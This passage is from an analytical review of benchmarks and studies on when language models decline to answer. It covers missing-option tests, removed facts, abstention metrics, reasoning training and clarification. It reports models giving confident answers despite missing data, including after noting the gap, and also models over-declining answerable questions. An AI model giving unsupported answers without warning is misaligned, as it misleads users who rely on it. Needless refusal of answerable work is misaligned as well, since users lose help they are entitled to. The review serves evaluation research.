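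A useful comparison is a hypothetical test-taker who knows the answers to a share *c* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. When the right option is absent, they choose "None of the above" on every question they know. On the others they guess among *k* distractors and "None of the above", so their abstention rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)/(*k* + 1). This equals their accuracy when the right option is present, so the deficit is zero for any *c* and *k*.

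A large deficit therefore can't come from ignorance and uniform guessing alone. One possible cause is that a model avoids "None of the above" when it guesses. If it never guessed that option, its abstention rate would be *c*, and the deficit would be (1 − *c*)/(*k* + 1). For GPT-5.2, *c* is about 0.71, which gives a deficit of 7 points. The other 21 points must come from questions where the model picked the right answer when it was listed but didn't choose "None of the above" when it was removed, as one would expect if the model picks the most plausible option.

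A deficit of zero isn't necessarily good. Llama 3.2 1B had a deficit of only 0.4 points on the JAMA cases because it scored about 24% on both versions, no better than guessing.

### Whether the deficit grows with scale

Guo and colleagues conclude that the deficit worsens as models get larger. The deficits below, in percentage points at *k* = 3, are calculated from the accuracy and abstention rates in their supplementary tables.

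| Family, from smallest to largest | JAMA cases | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 23.2, 31.9, 33.0, 39.2 | 23.1, 34.5, 37.3, 44.5 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 8B, 70B) | 0.4, 9.8, 35.5 | 7.9, −16.1, 37.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B, 72B) | 25.8, 13.9, 32.4, 40.3 | 29.2, 5.0, 25.9, 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 (4B, 8B, 14B, 32B) | 25.5, 22.8, 23.4, 26.3 | 23.0, 16.6, 22.7, 23.2 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2) | 39.4, 27.8 | 29.2, 18.2 |

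The claim fits Gemma 3 and, on the JAMA cases, Llama. In Qwen 2.5, the largest model has the largest deficit, but the second smallest model has the smallest. The deficit is roughly flat across the Qwen 3 models, and it is smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of either model, but GPT-5.2 is newer and more accurate. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 78.2% of the answer-absent items and answered only 62.1% of the ordinary items correctly, so its deficit is negative.

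The deficit can grow with model size even when larger models abstain more. Gemma 3's abstention rate on the JAMA cases rose from 7.3% for the smallest model to 19.5% for the largest, but its accuracy rose faster, from 30.5% to 58.7%. A model with low accuracy can't have a large deficit, because the deficit is its accuracy minus its abstention rate. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate, but in their table its abstention rate on the JAMA cases at *k* = 3 is the highest of all 17 models.

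Kim and Jung's results don't fit a general rule that scale makes models less humble. The same difference between accuracy and abstention was smaller in larger models, falling from 13.0 points for GPT-5-nano to 11.9 for GPT-5-mini and 9.9 for GPT-5, and from 30.3 for GPT-4.1-nano to 26.3 for GPT-4.1-mini. These are maths questions, so results on medical ones could differ.

### How much faulty items could explain

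Another problem with CLEAR's answer-absent items is that Guo and colleagues don't report having clinicians check that the remaining options are wrong. The JAMA cases ask "What would you do next?", and several next steps can be reasonable.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that 32% of CLEAR's MedQA questions, the share that dropped out of Bedi and colleagues' sample, have one defensible option among their four distractors. CLEAR draws distractors at random, so the defensible one would appear in 8% of items at *k* = 1, 16% at *k* = 2, 24% at *k* = 3 and 32% at *k* = 4. A perfect model would choose the defensible option whenever it appeared and abstain on the other items.

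| Distractors | Perfect model with these faulty items | GPT-5.2 on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 84% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 76% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 68% | 65.0% |

The close match is probably partly luck, because GPT-5.2 makes real mistakes too and the 32% comes from a single check of 100 questions. But without a similar check of CLEAR's items, nobody can say how much of GPT-5.2's shortfall on MedQA comes from the model's own errors. Faulty items can't explain all the failures, since models in the other two studies also failed on questions that had passed a check. The remedy requiring the least work would be for clinicians to review the questions on which the strongest models agree on the same remaining option, plus a random sample of the rest.

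### Why rejecting every option is harder

To choose the right answer, a model only has to rank it first. To reject a whole list when it can't work out the answer independently, it has to find something wrong with every option. If it wrongly accepts each distractor 20% of the time, independently, it will reject a list of one distractor 80% of the time, two 64% and three 51%. GPT-5.2's abstention rates on the JAMA cases were close to these, at 83.8%, 63.0% and 50.7%. Guo and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.2's abstention rate falls three to four times as fast as its accuracy when they add distractors, but independent errors would produce a steep fall even if the model had no special aversion to abstaining.

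People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the right answer. This drop of about 20 points is larger than o3-mini's on the medical questions and smaller than Llama 3.3 70B's, although the questions were different. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) cites studies in which the "None of the above" option lowered examinees' confidence and led them to avoid it even when it was correct. In a small study, Góral and colleagues found that people also tend to follow the instruction and pick one of the wrong options.

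Test designers disagree about whether to use the option. One worry is that it gives credit for partial knowledge. A student who can see that 30 mg and 660 mg are both wrong can earn the point without knowing that the right dose is 300 mg. A student who miscalculates the dose as 350 mg can earn it too, because that answer isn't on the list either. Kim and Jung reduce this problem by using only questions that the model had already solved. Tam and colleagues cite work by Rich and Johanson, who found that the option had little effect on a test's overall reliability. Items with it separated strong students from weak ones about as well as items without it.

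The human results weaken the claim that a drop in score proves a model can't reason, because the students' scores also dropped and few people would conclude that the students can't reason. The drop still matters because a doctor who uses a model to choose among three diagnoses needs to know how often it will pick one when all three are wrong, even if a colleague would sometimes do the same. To find out whether the model is worse than a colleague, the tester would have to give both the same questions.

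### Mixing items with and without the right answer

In CLEAR's main comparison, "None of the above" appears only when it is correct. A model that chose it every time it appeared would abstain perfectly and lose no accuracy, because the ordinary items don't offer it. If such a model had GPT-5.2's accuracy on the JAMA cases, its humility deficit would be −21.5, which would look like exceptional caution. Llama 3.1 8B's negative deficit on MedQA is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the model may have been good at noticing missing answers or may have chosen "None of the above" too readily.

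In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that read chest X-rays, including on a task where the correct answer was "None of the above". LLaVA, a general-purpose model, did well on this task, and the researchers attribute that to its tendency to select that option.

Training can produce the same tendency. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on examples in which "None of the above" was sometimes the right option and sometimes a wrong one. The more effective of two methods raised the model's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "None of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong. A test with only the first kind of question would have shown only the improvement.

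The remedy is to include "None of the above" on every item and make it correct on only some. Elhady and colleagues replace one option at random with "None of the above", so it is correct in about a quarter of four-option questions. They use a classifier to find best-answer questions and leave those unchanged. Across 18 open models and six benchmarks, accuracy fell by about 12 points. That figure doesn't show which kind of error the models made. A model that knew every answer but never chose "None of the above" would score 75% on the four-option questions.

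It is therefore better to report the two kinds of error separately, as *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does. In one of its tests, models answered questions about long passages, and every question offered "none of these" as an option. The researchers removed the right answer from two in five questions but kept the number of options the same for all of them, so that a model couldn't use the length of the list as a clue.

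| Model | Chose an option when the answer was missing | Declined when the answer was present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.3% | 8.7% |

The first two models did almost equally well on the questions with missing answers, but Gemini 3.6 Flash also declined over a quarter of the questions it should have answered, as the last column shows. These models answered without extended reasoning, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

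The dosing item needs only a small change to fit this design. One version offers 30 mg, 300 mg and "None of the above", and the other offers 30 mg, 660 mg and "None of the above". A tester can require a model to get both versions right to earn credit. A model that always or never chose "None of the above" would then earn no credit. With three options in each version, random guessing would earn credit one time in nine.

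## Removing information the question needs

A tester can also remove a fact from the question itself, as in the dosing item without the child's weight. Any definite reply then has to include a guess. Users often leave out facts because they don't realise the answer depends on them.

### Deleting one necessary fact

The tester starts with an item that has a known answer and writes out the solution. For the dosing item, the solution is 15 mg per kg × 20 kg = 300 mg, so the answer depends on both the dose per kilogram and the weight. The tester deletes one of these two values, tidies the wording and keeps the original item for comparison.

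The tester then has to check that more than one answer is now possible. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) defines a problem as underspecified if and only if the value it asks for cannot be inferred from the information given. One way to prove this is to find two values for the missing fact that fit the rest of the text but give different answers. If the child's weight is missing, she could weigh 10 kg and need 150 mg, or weigh 20 kg and need 300 mg. The item would fail this check if another sentence said that she was 2 kg heavier than her 18 kg brother.

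*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates these steps. A language model splits a problem into background, conditions and question, then draws the solution as a graph that links each condition to the steps that depend on it. It picks a condition on the path to the answer, deletes or changes it, and rewrites the problem so that it reads smoothly. In one problem, a contestant gains 5 points for each right answer and loses 2 for each wrong one. She answers all ten questions and scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered problem replaces the point values with a statement that right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. She could still have got seven right, but also nine, if a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 7.

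An automatic filter removed altered problems that still had an answer. Human experts labelled 556 candidates and found that about one in 18 of those the filter had accepted were unsuitable. People then checked all 274 items in the final test, the Missing-Premise Benchmark.

Even so, some of the benchmark's questions look misprinted rather than incomplete. One asks how many pairs (*b*, *c*) satisfy a condition on two equations, but the equations contain *b* and *z*. Most readers would assume that *z* should be *c*. The benchmark gives a model 25 points out of 100 for stating this assumption and answering, and 50 for just declining to answer.

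### One missing fact or no context at all

Kirichenko and colleagues used a quicker method for AbstentionBench. They took questions that give some context before the final question from GSM8K, GPQA and the maths parts of MMLU. They deleted all the context from a copy of each one and kept the original as the answerable version. The dosing item would become "How much should the child get?", with no medicine, dose or weight.

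Removing all the context and keeping only the final question needs less checking, because very few questions remain solvable. But it also makes the gap obvious. A model that invents a problem to fit the question has failed badly, but one that declines to answer may still overlook a single missing number in an otherwise complete problem. A model that saw GSM8K in training might also recall the original answer from the final question alone. Testers can check for this by comparing the model's replies to the altered items with the original answer key.

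Some recent models handle obvious gaps well. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model did not make up the missing input on 93.8% of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder.

Scores are much lower on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, where the altered problems read like complete ones. The benchmark gives 0 for inventing a fact without saying so, 25 for stating an assumption and answering, 50 for abstaining, 75 for answering with a formula and 100 for asking for the missing fact. GPT-5 averaged 20, and the other models that Tong and colleagues listed averaged 4 to 12. A program that always replied "there isn't enough information" would have scored 50, because the benchmark has no complete problems on which that reply would lose points.

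### Other reasons for not answering

A missing fact is only one reason a question may lack a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their datasets into six scenarios, which can overlap. The examples here are variations on the dosing item.

| Scenario | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | The dose is 15 mg per kg. How much should a child get? | The child's weight |
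| Underspecified intent | How much should she get today? | Whether the user means one dose or the day's total |
| False premise | At 15 mg per kg, why does a 20 kg child need 660 mg? | A correction, since the dose is 300 mg |
| Stale | Is this medicine still on sale? | An up-to-date source |
| Subjective | Does the syrup taste better than the tablets? | The child's own opinion |
| Answer unknown | How many children will need this medicine in 2050? | Nothing available today |

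QuestBench distinguishes more sharply between ambiguous and underspecified questions. An ambiguous question has several readings, each with an answer, while an underspecified one can't be answered even when its meaning is clear. A model can therefore answer an ambiguous question by covering each reading, but if a question leaves out a weight, the model can't list every possible value.

False premises often don't call for abstention. *When and What to Ask* (2026) keeps all the facts in a question and adds a confident but wrong claim, such as a faulty step of algebra. The model has to correct the claim before answering. Declining would be a failure, because the question is still answerable.

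Whether a question is stale depends on the model. AbstentionBench counts a question from FreshQA, one of its datasets, as unanswerable only if the answer has changed since the model's training data ended. A newer model, or an older one that can search the web, may therefore be able to answer the same question. For these reasons, a single abstention rate across all six scenarios is hard to interpret.

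### Abstention recall and precision

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable items, and a model declines 60 of the unanswerable items and 20 of the answerable ones.

| | Declines | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable items | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Answerable items | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable items that the model declines, here 60%. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted, here 75% (60 of 80). *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable items that the model declines, here 20%.

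Recall can mislead on its own because a model that declines everything gets 100%. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, the test based on Arctic research papers, ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the items when the right answer was among the options. When a distractor replaced the right answer, the rate rose by 11.1 percentage points, giving a recall of about 74%. This recall is misleading because the model declined most of the items either way. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, by contrast, never declined an item that contained the right answer.

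Precision has a different weakness. It depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the test. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the model in the example would decline 60 of them and 180 of the 900 answerable ones. Its precision would fall from 75% to 25% although its behaviour hadn't changed.

Some studies combine recall and precision into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. *TIAR* (2026) uses it as its main measure of abstention. The model in the example has an F1 of 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. A model that declined all 200 items would have 100% recall and 50% precision, which also gives an F1 of 0.67. Reporting recall and over-abstention side by side is safer because it shows the difference between these models.

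Twins allow a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the model answers the intact item and declines the incomplete one. If the items in the example were 100 pairs of twins, this share could be from 40% to 60%, depending on how often the model declined both items in a pair.

### What AbstentionBench found

AbstentionBench contains 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and added their altered versions of GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU. They used a small language model to classify each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. They focused on recall because precision was generally high among the models they tested.

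Recall varied from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall. Average recall was almost the same across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. This result covers only one family, and an average over such varied datasets could hide gains on some and losses on others.

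Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. They also abstained less on maths and science questions, the subjects their training emphasised. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse, depending on the dataset. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

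A further experiment tested the published checkpoints from each training stage of Tülu 3, an open model. The model abstained less often after the last stage, which rewarded it for answers that a program could verify. A plausible explanation is that a model never receives such a reward for pointing out that a problem has no answer.

Two pairs are a small sample, but later results are broadly similar. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The ordinary models did better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models did worse at abstaining.

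Reasoning training often seems to reduce abstention, but not always. Tong and colleagues found that training on answerable problems alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score on their benchmark from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 3.3 to 6.2. The Qwen models had already been trained on the team's own synthetic data, so part of their drop may be the loss of what they gained from that training.

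### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that information is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) saw signs of the second failure in reasoning models, which wrote down doubts in their reasoning and then gave definite answers.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems altered to be unsolvable, with instructions to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so on 17–54% of the problems. Otherwise they either invented the missing details or repeated their reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. Unlike in AbstentionBench's Llama comparison, the larger model in each family abstained more often.

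The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were over 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that information about solvability is present inside the models, but not that they use it. By then the reasoning may already contain sentences such as "the problem doesn't define this operation", and a probe could be detecting little more than those sentences.

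The researchers got better evidence by monitoring the probes during reasoning and prompting the model to consider abstaining when the signal was strong. Abstention by R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point. A signal too crude to act on would probably have reduced accuracy more.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured failures to detect missing information separately from failures to abstain after detecting it, by having a language model read the written reasoning. After training that included incomplete problems, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters detected the missing information in 77.8% of such problems but abstained on only 63.6%. It therefore detected the gap but still answered in at least 14% of cases. The larger share of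 the failures came from the 22% of cases where it did not detect the gap.

The paper also reports that "frontier" models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of underspecified questions. The lowest figure matches that of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before the extra training, so the range is a poor guide to how often the leading models of 2026 abstain on such questions.

### Training models to stop sooner

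If a model notices a gap early, any further reasoning gives it more chances to invent the missing fact. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. They therefore designed a reward that penalises whatever comes afterwards:

*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *a* is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model abstains correctly after 40 sentences, having mentioned the gap in the tenth. It earns 0.625. If it had stopped after 12 sentences, it would have earned about 0.92.

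Training this way raised abstention recall by an average of 17.5 points across three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion, although the paper's summary gives the gain as 14.7%. It also made reasoning 44% shorter and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. A plain penalty on length shortened the reasoning further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

The experiment only partly supports the claim in the paper's title that efficient reasoning improves abstention. Rewarding only correct responses, with no length penalty, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by just 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which may account for much of the improvement under every reward. The clearest advantage of the new reward is that it saves computation without the larger loss of accuracy.

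Training on more incomplete problems also involves a trade-off. When Tong and colleagues raised the share of incomplete problems among the training questions from 10% to 50%, their model's score on incomplete problems rose from 28 to 53, but its accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems fell from 92% to 82%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 questions to people and analysed responses from 83 participants. People recognised unanswerable questions more often than any of the untrained reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison favours people somewhat, because they saw examples of both kinds beforehand and had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before writing anything. The models wrote free replies, though their prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

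### Spreadsheets with missing or conflicting data

Leading models still do badly when information is missing from a file instead of from the question. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about spreadsheets and other data files. The models could write and run code. The benchmark has 1,205 items in which an alteration makes the question unanswerable and 1,135 in which the files change but the answer doesn't.

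Five kinds of alteration delete something the analysis needs, such as a column, a file or the data for a later step. Two others create a conflict, either by giving incompatible values for the same fact or by putting the same heading on columns that mean different things. After each change, a program checked the edit and a language model tried to answer the question without being told what had changed. The second check matters because data files often contain the same information twice. For example, a model may be able to rebuild a deleted column of totals from the monthly figures. Ten experts then reviewed the candidates, and about 86% passed.

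A full refusal, which includes a request for clarification, earns one point if it gives the right reason. A partial refusal, which mentions the problem but still supplies an answer, earns half a point. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, at only 24.2%, followed by Qwen3.7-Max at 14.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 13.6%. The half points considerably affect the scores, as the results on one of the two source datasets show.

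| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 20.5% | 66.5% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.0% | 9.1% | 79.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9.6% | 10.1% | 80.3% | 14.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Sonnet 5 by almost 8 points overall but by only 2 in full refusals. Whether GPT-5.5's partial refusals deserve half credit depends on how they are used. A warning followed by a number helps someone who reads the warning, but not a program that copies the number into a report.

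Across all models, the average score was 16.5% on items with missing data and 0.5% on items with conflicting data. Missing data sometimes causes an error in the code, whereas code given two conflicting values can use one of them and finish normally. In most of the failures the researchers inspected, the model gave an unsupported answer with no warning.

These scores don't measure over-abstention, since a model that refused every question would get 100%. The items with unchanged answers only partly check for it, because the researchers scored each model just on the items it had answered correctly in their original form. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on these, failing 9.1% of the time after a harmless change, while GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the time.

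TrustDABench and AbstentionBench use such different items that their scores can't show whether models have improved since early 2025. The newer results suggest that progress is uneven. Mythos Preview rarely invented a missing attachment. GPT-5.5 recognised over half of the unanswerable medical questions in MetaMedQA, but rarely stopped when a spreadsheet lacked the data it needed.

### When asking or investigating is better

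If a parent asks what dose to give a child but leaves out the child's weight, "I don't know" is honest but a poor reply, because the parent still needs a dose. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) accept that a model should decline some questions, such as what the weather will be in 2050. For others, they argue that it should find out why it is uncertain and act on the cause. It should search if a document is missing, ask the user if the question is ambiguous, and reason for longer if the question is merely hard.

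The ConfuseBench test has 650 cases, of which 250 have missing documents, 250 have ambiguous questions and 150 are too hard for a model to answer directly. The best of six models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the right remedy 55% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time. A model that treated every case as ambiguous would have scored 38%, and some models nearly always did this. Llama 3 70B correctly identified 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of the missing documents and 2% of the cases that were too hard for it. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the search returns a page about London. The model might ask whether the user means London instead of searching again.

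A model that asks for missing information must also choose the right question. QuestBench removes one necessary fact from each problem and has the model pick a question from a list. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the useful question is how many she had at first, not how many she ate. Leading models of 2024 and early 2025 scored over 80% on school maths problems like this, but under 50% on logic and planning problems, including some they could solve when nothing was missing.

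Agents can waste a lot of work if they ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a fact from the instructions for multi-step tasks and supplied it at different points. On one benchmark, when the missing fact was the goal of the task, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40% if the fact was never supplied, 78% if it arrived after 10% of the work, and 39% if it arrived after 70%. A missing data source did less damage because agents could partly make up for it by exploring.

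In a separate experiment, the agents could ask a simulated user for the missing fact. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label is hard to justify from these figures because every task was incomplete. Some of the gaps were harmless, but showing that a model asks too much would require testing it on complete tasks.

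*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, scores an agent by combining the share of its questions that are useful with the share of the obstacles that they uncover, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found that recognising when a question is needed and asking one that resolves the problem are separate abilities. Most of the models it tested scored below 40% on searches that required both.

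Asking is the right target when the user is available and probably has the missing fact. It is less useful when the model couldn't answer even with a reply. Under the criteria in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a model should therefore ask only if different readings of the question lead to different answers that it can reliably provide. When the fact is in a file or on the web, the model should look there before asking. Abstaining is the right target when nobody can supply the fact or nobody is available to ask, such as when the model is processing records overnight. Even then, it helps to say what is missing.

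The Missing-Premise Benchmark always ranks asking for the missing information above giving a formula, which seems too rigid. An answer such as "15 mg per kg, so 300 mg if the child weighs 20 kg" lets a parent who knows the weight work out the dose at once, whereas a question requires another exchange. A formula is less helpful if it involves several unknowns or if a mistake in applying it would be dangerous.

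A tester can add a simulated user to the dosing item to check whether the model asks for missing information. The simulated user knows that the child weighs 20 kg but mentions it only if the model asks, and the model earns credit for reaching 300 mg. Running the intact version, which states the weight, with the same simulated user shows whether the model also asks for a weight it already has.

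## Offering a way to abstain and recognising it

How often a model abstains depends partly on whether and how the tester offers abstention. The tester can list it among the options, allow it in the instructions, or not mention it. If the model replies in free text, someone also has to decide which replies count as abstentions, and mistakes in doing so can easily change the measured abstention rate by more than the difference between models.

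### Three ways to let a model decline

For the dosing item without the child's weight, the tester could add "Not enough information" to the list of doses or "If you can't work out the dose, say so" to the instructions. The tester could also leave the question as it is and see what the model writes.

Listing abstention as an answer option makes grading easiest, but it also reveals that declining may be right. This format therefore measures whether the model can recognise missing information when reminded to look for it. An instruction about abstaining measures much the same ability, though the result depends on how strongly the tester words it. Only a prompt that never mentions abstention measures default behaviour, which is what a parent typing the question into a chatbot would get.

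Comparing a model's responses to at least two of these versions helps explain a failure. If the model declines only when the option is listed, it can probably detect the missing weight but doesn't normally act on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern in the test by Góral and colleagues, where it almost never rejected two wrong answers to a sum when given no warning. A model that fails in both versions may not notice that the weight is missing.

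Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) describing the kinds of question a model shouldn't answer. The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without a significant loss of precision. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if precision held up, most of the extra abstentions were on questions the models shouldn't answer, so they could already recognise many of them.

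Instructions can also push a model to abstain when it shouldn't. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) warned models that some questions might have no correct answer and told them to choose "5" to avoid an error, although all 1,000 questions were answerable. This is a reasonable way to study which questions a model declines first, but the resulting abstention rate is weak evidence of how cautious the model would be without the warning.

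### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

In CLEAR, Guo and colleagues compared three wordings of a listed option by replacing the right answer to each question with one of them. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 51% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. The averages across all 17 models followed the same order on all three datasets. With a single distractor, models chose "I need assistance" only 36% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Step-by-step reasoning raised the rates for all three phrases but didn't close the gaps.

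Guo and colleagues suspect that models abstain less readily when the wording gives them less authority. But the phrases also differ in meaning, so a model might treat them differently for reasons unrelated to authority. If the dosing item offers only 30 mg and 660 mg, "None of the above" is literally correct. For a model that has worked out the dose, "I don't know" is false, and so is "I need assistance". (On the JAMA cases, which ask for the next step, "I need assistance" could pass for calling a specialist.) Choosing 660 mg is still unjustified, because that answer is also false and more dangerous.

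Two other experiments help separate these explanations. Kim and Jung always called the option "ABSTAIN" but changed the condition for choosing it. On maths questions that each model had previously solved in every run, all six models chose a wrong option more often when told to abstain "if unsure" than when told to abstain if no choice was correct. The difference ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points. Because the models had already solved these questions, they may have been following the "if unsure" instruction literally when they didn't abstain, even though they failed the test.

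In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) did roughly the reverse: they kept the option's role and changed its name. They gave three small commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions with a third option called "Unknown", "Indeterminate" or "I don't know". A model that answers "Indeterminate" makes a claim about the problem, while one that answers "I don't know" admits ignorance. Under the authority explanation, models should therefore prefer "Indeterminate", but the abstention rates did not differ significantly. Even using the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

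These results suggest that the condition a phrase states or implies matters more than how authoritative it sounds, but neither experiment used medical cases. A direct test would repeat CLEAR with the same instruction for all three phrases, such as "choose this if no listed answer is right".

The tester should also check whether the prompts state a penalty for wrong answers. If a model answers as it would in an ordinary exam, where wrong answers lose no marks, it will tend to guess instead of choosing "I don't know". Guo and colleagues say their prompts explain when to choose each option, but they mention no penalty for a wrong answer. Unless the full prompts in their supplement state one, a low rate of "I don't know" may partly reflect this kind of guessing instead of overconfidence.

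### Adding "I don't know" beside "None of the above"

In a further test, Guo and colleagues offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know" alongside three distractors. They told models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out every answer and the second if they weren't certain enough to decide. On average, models chose "I don't know" on 5–9% of items and a wrong option on 52–71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

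According to the study's abstract, just including "I don't know" increases wrong choices, but the averages don't support this as a general claim. The figures below for the original list come from the study's table of abstention rates with direct answers. The "None of the above" figures for the longer list are the remainder after subtracting the other two choices.

| Dataset | Wrong option, before and after | "None of the above", before and after | "I don't know", after |
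|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 68%, 63% | 32%, 29% | 8% |
| MedQA | 62%, 52% | 38%, 39% | 9% |
| JAMA cases | 74%, 71% | 26%, 24% | 5% |

On average, wrong choices fell on all three datasets, and "I don't know" seems to have mostly replaced wrong answers rather than correct ones. A tester would hope for this, though the effect is small.

Individual models behaved less predictably. Guo and colleagues expected the new option to draw uncertain answers away from the other options, but only four of the 17 models shifted this way on the JAMA cases. The other 13 hardly used it. Some of them chose "None of the above" more often and wrong options less often. The researchers call this illogical, but it is still an improvement, since "None of the above" is the right answer to every one of these items. The rest, including GPT-5.2, chose wrong options more often.

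GPT-5.2's wrong choices rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases, or 12 answers out of 400. That could be sampling error, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. If 46 changed to a wrong option and 34 changed away from one, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. On MedQA, GPT-5.2's wrong choices fell by 2 points. With step-by-step reasoning, they fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. Those larger changes are harder to attribute to chance, but they don't show a consistent effect of offering "I don't know".

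The effect on four of the smallest models is too large to be sampling error. On the two sets of exam questions, adding an "I don't know" option raised their wrong choices by 10–30 points when they reasoned step by step, but sharply reduced them when they answered directly. Testing these models with only one style of prompt would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### "Unknown" and "I'm not sure" in other tests

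An option to abstain can also make models decline questions they could answer. In the true-or-false test by Ling and colleagues, every question had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of them. Average accuracy fell by 19.8 points, from about 79% to 60%. On four-option questions from other datasets, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions that models had declined, the models got about 66% right. Corrected for guessing, this score suggests they knew the answers to only about a third of these questions.

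Ling and colleagues call the effect "Abstention Inflation" and argue that models imitate the look of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty, which seems only partly right. With "Unknown" available, the models answered 65.5% of the questions and got 59.5% of the total right, so their accuracy on the questions they answered was about 91%, well above the original 79%. They were evidently declining the questions they were more likely to get wrong. They also chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the questions in a separate set where it was the right answer.

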